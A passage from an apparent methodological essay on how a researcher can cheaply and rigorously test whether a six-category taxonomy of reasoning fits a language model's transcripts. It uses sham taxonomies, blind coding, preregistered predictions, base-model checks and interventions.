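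| Steered reading | Shams fit as well | No better than shuffled | Match stays | Little agreement | Match stays |
| Loose matching or selective reporting | Shams fit as well | No better than shuffled | Match stays | Little agreement | Match stays |
| A measurement built from the theory | Tools built from shams work as well | Predictions win | Match stays | Little agreement | Match stays |

Real results will be messier than the table, which assumes, for instance, that coders don't know the predictions and that any contamination happened in pretraining. Several rival explanations could also apply at once.

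The theory and a common origin in human writing differ only in the column for a second method. If the model has picked up the habit of writing "wait, let me check" from human writing, blind coders will find it, predictions about it will succeed, and it will remain when every document about the theory is removed. But the phrase may have nothing to do with whether the model repairs an error in its working.

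Comparing the base model or filtering the training text can't refute the causal claim, because a process can cause the behaviour even if the model learned it in training. Those tests are relevant to the claims that the categories arose without anyone putting them there, or that every capable reasoner would have them.

### The cheapest order of tests

A researcher with 500 transcripts and little money should start with the tests that could make the expensive ones unnecessary. She can write down which claim she is making and check the system prompt and any memory file for terms from her theory for free. If those terms appear in either place, she should discard these transcripts and collect new ones.

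She can then have blind coders apply her taxonomy and ten sham taxonomies to the transcripts. If most of the shams fit as well as hers, she should stop. She can keep the six names as a convenient way to talk about the model, but the match isn't evidence for anything more.

Suppose her taxonomy fits much better. Next she chooses six kinds of task and preregisters which category will be most typical of each, for example that self-correction will go with arithmetic. Coders who don't know her predictions read new transcripts and pair the categories with the tasks. Random pairing would match one of her predictions on average. If the coders' pairing does no better, the inquiry ends, because she has no evidence that she knows when the model uses each kind of reasoning. Random pairing would match four or more only about 2% of the time (16 of the 720 possible pairings), so four correct predictions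 would be unlikely to be luck.

New conversations with neutral prompts are also easy to run, and so are tests on a base model if the developer has released one. If all six categories disappear in these checks, she has to give up the claim that they arose without anyone training or prompting them in. If only appeals to authority disappear, she has to give up the claim for that category alone. Anyone interested only in the causal claim can skip the base model.

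The second method takes more work because she has to design an intervention for each category. She could begin with deduction and self-correction and fill in the matrix from the start of this section. If rated self-correction correlated only .05 with how often the model repairs an error, and both measurements were reliable, she should stop claiming that the passages she labelled show an error-correcting process. If the results looked like the invented ones, a common origin in writing habits would no longer explain the match for these two categories, but she would still have to test the other four.

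Training new models on filtered text comes last because it is by far the most expensive method. She needs it only if she claims that any capable reasoner would develop the six processes. If the filtered model could still reason well but no longer showed the match, that would be strong evidence against her claim.
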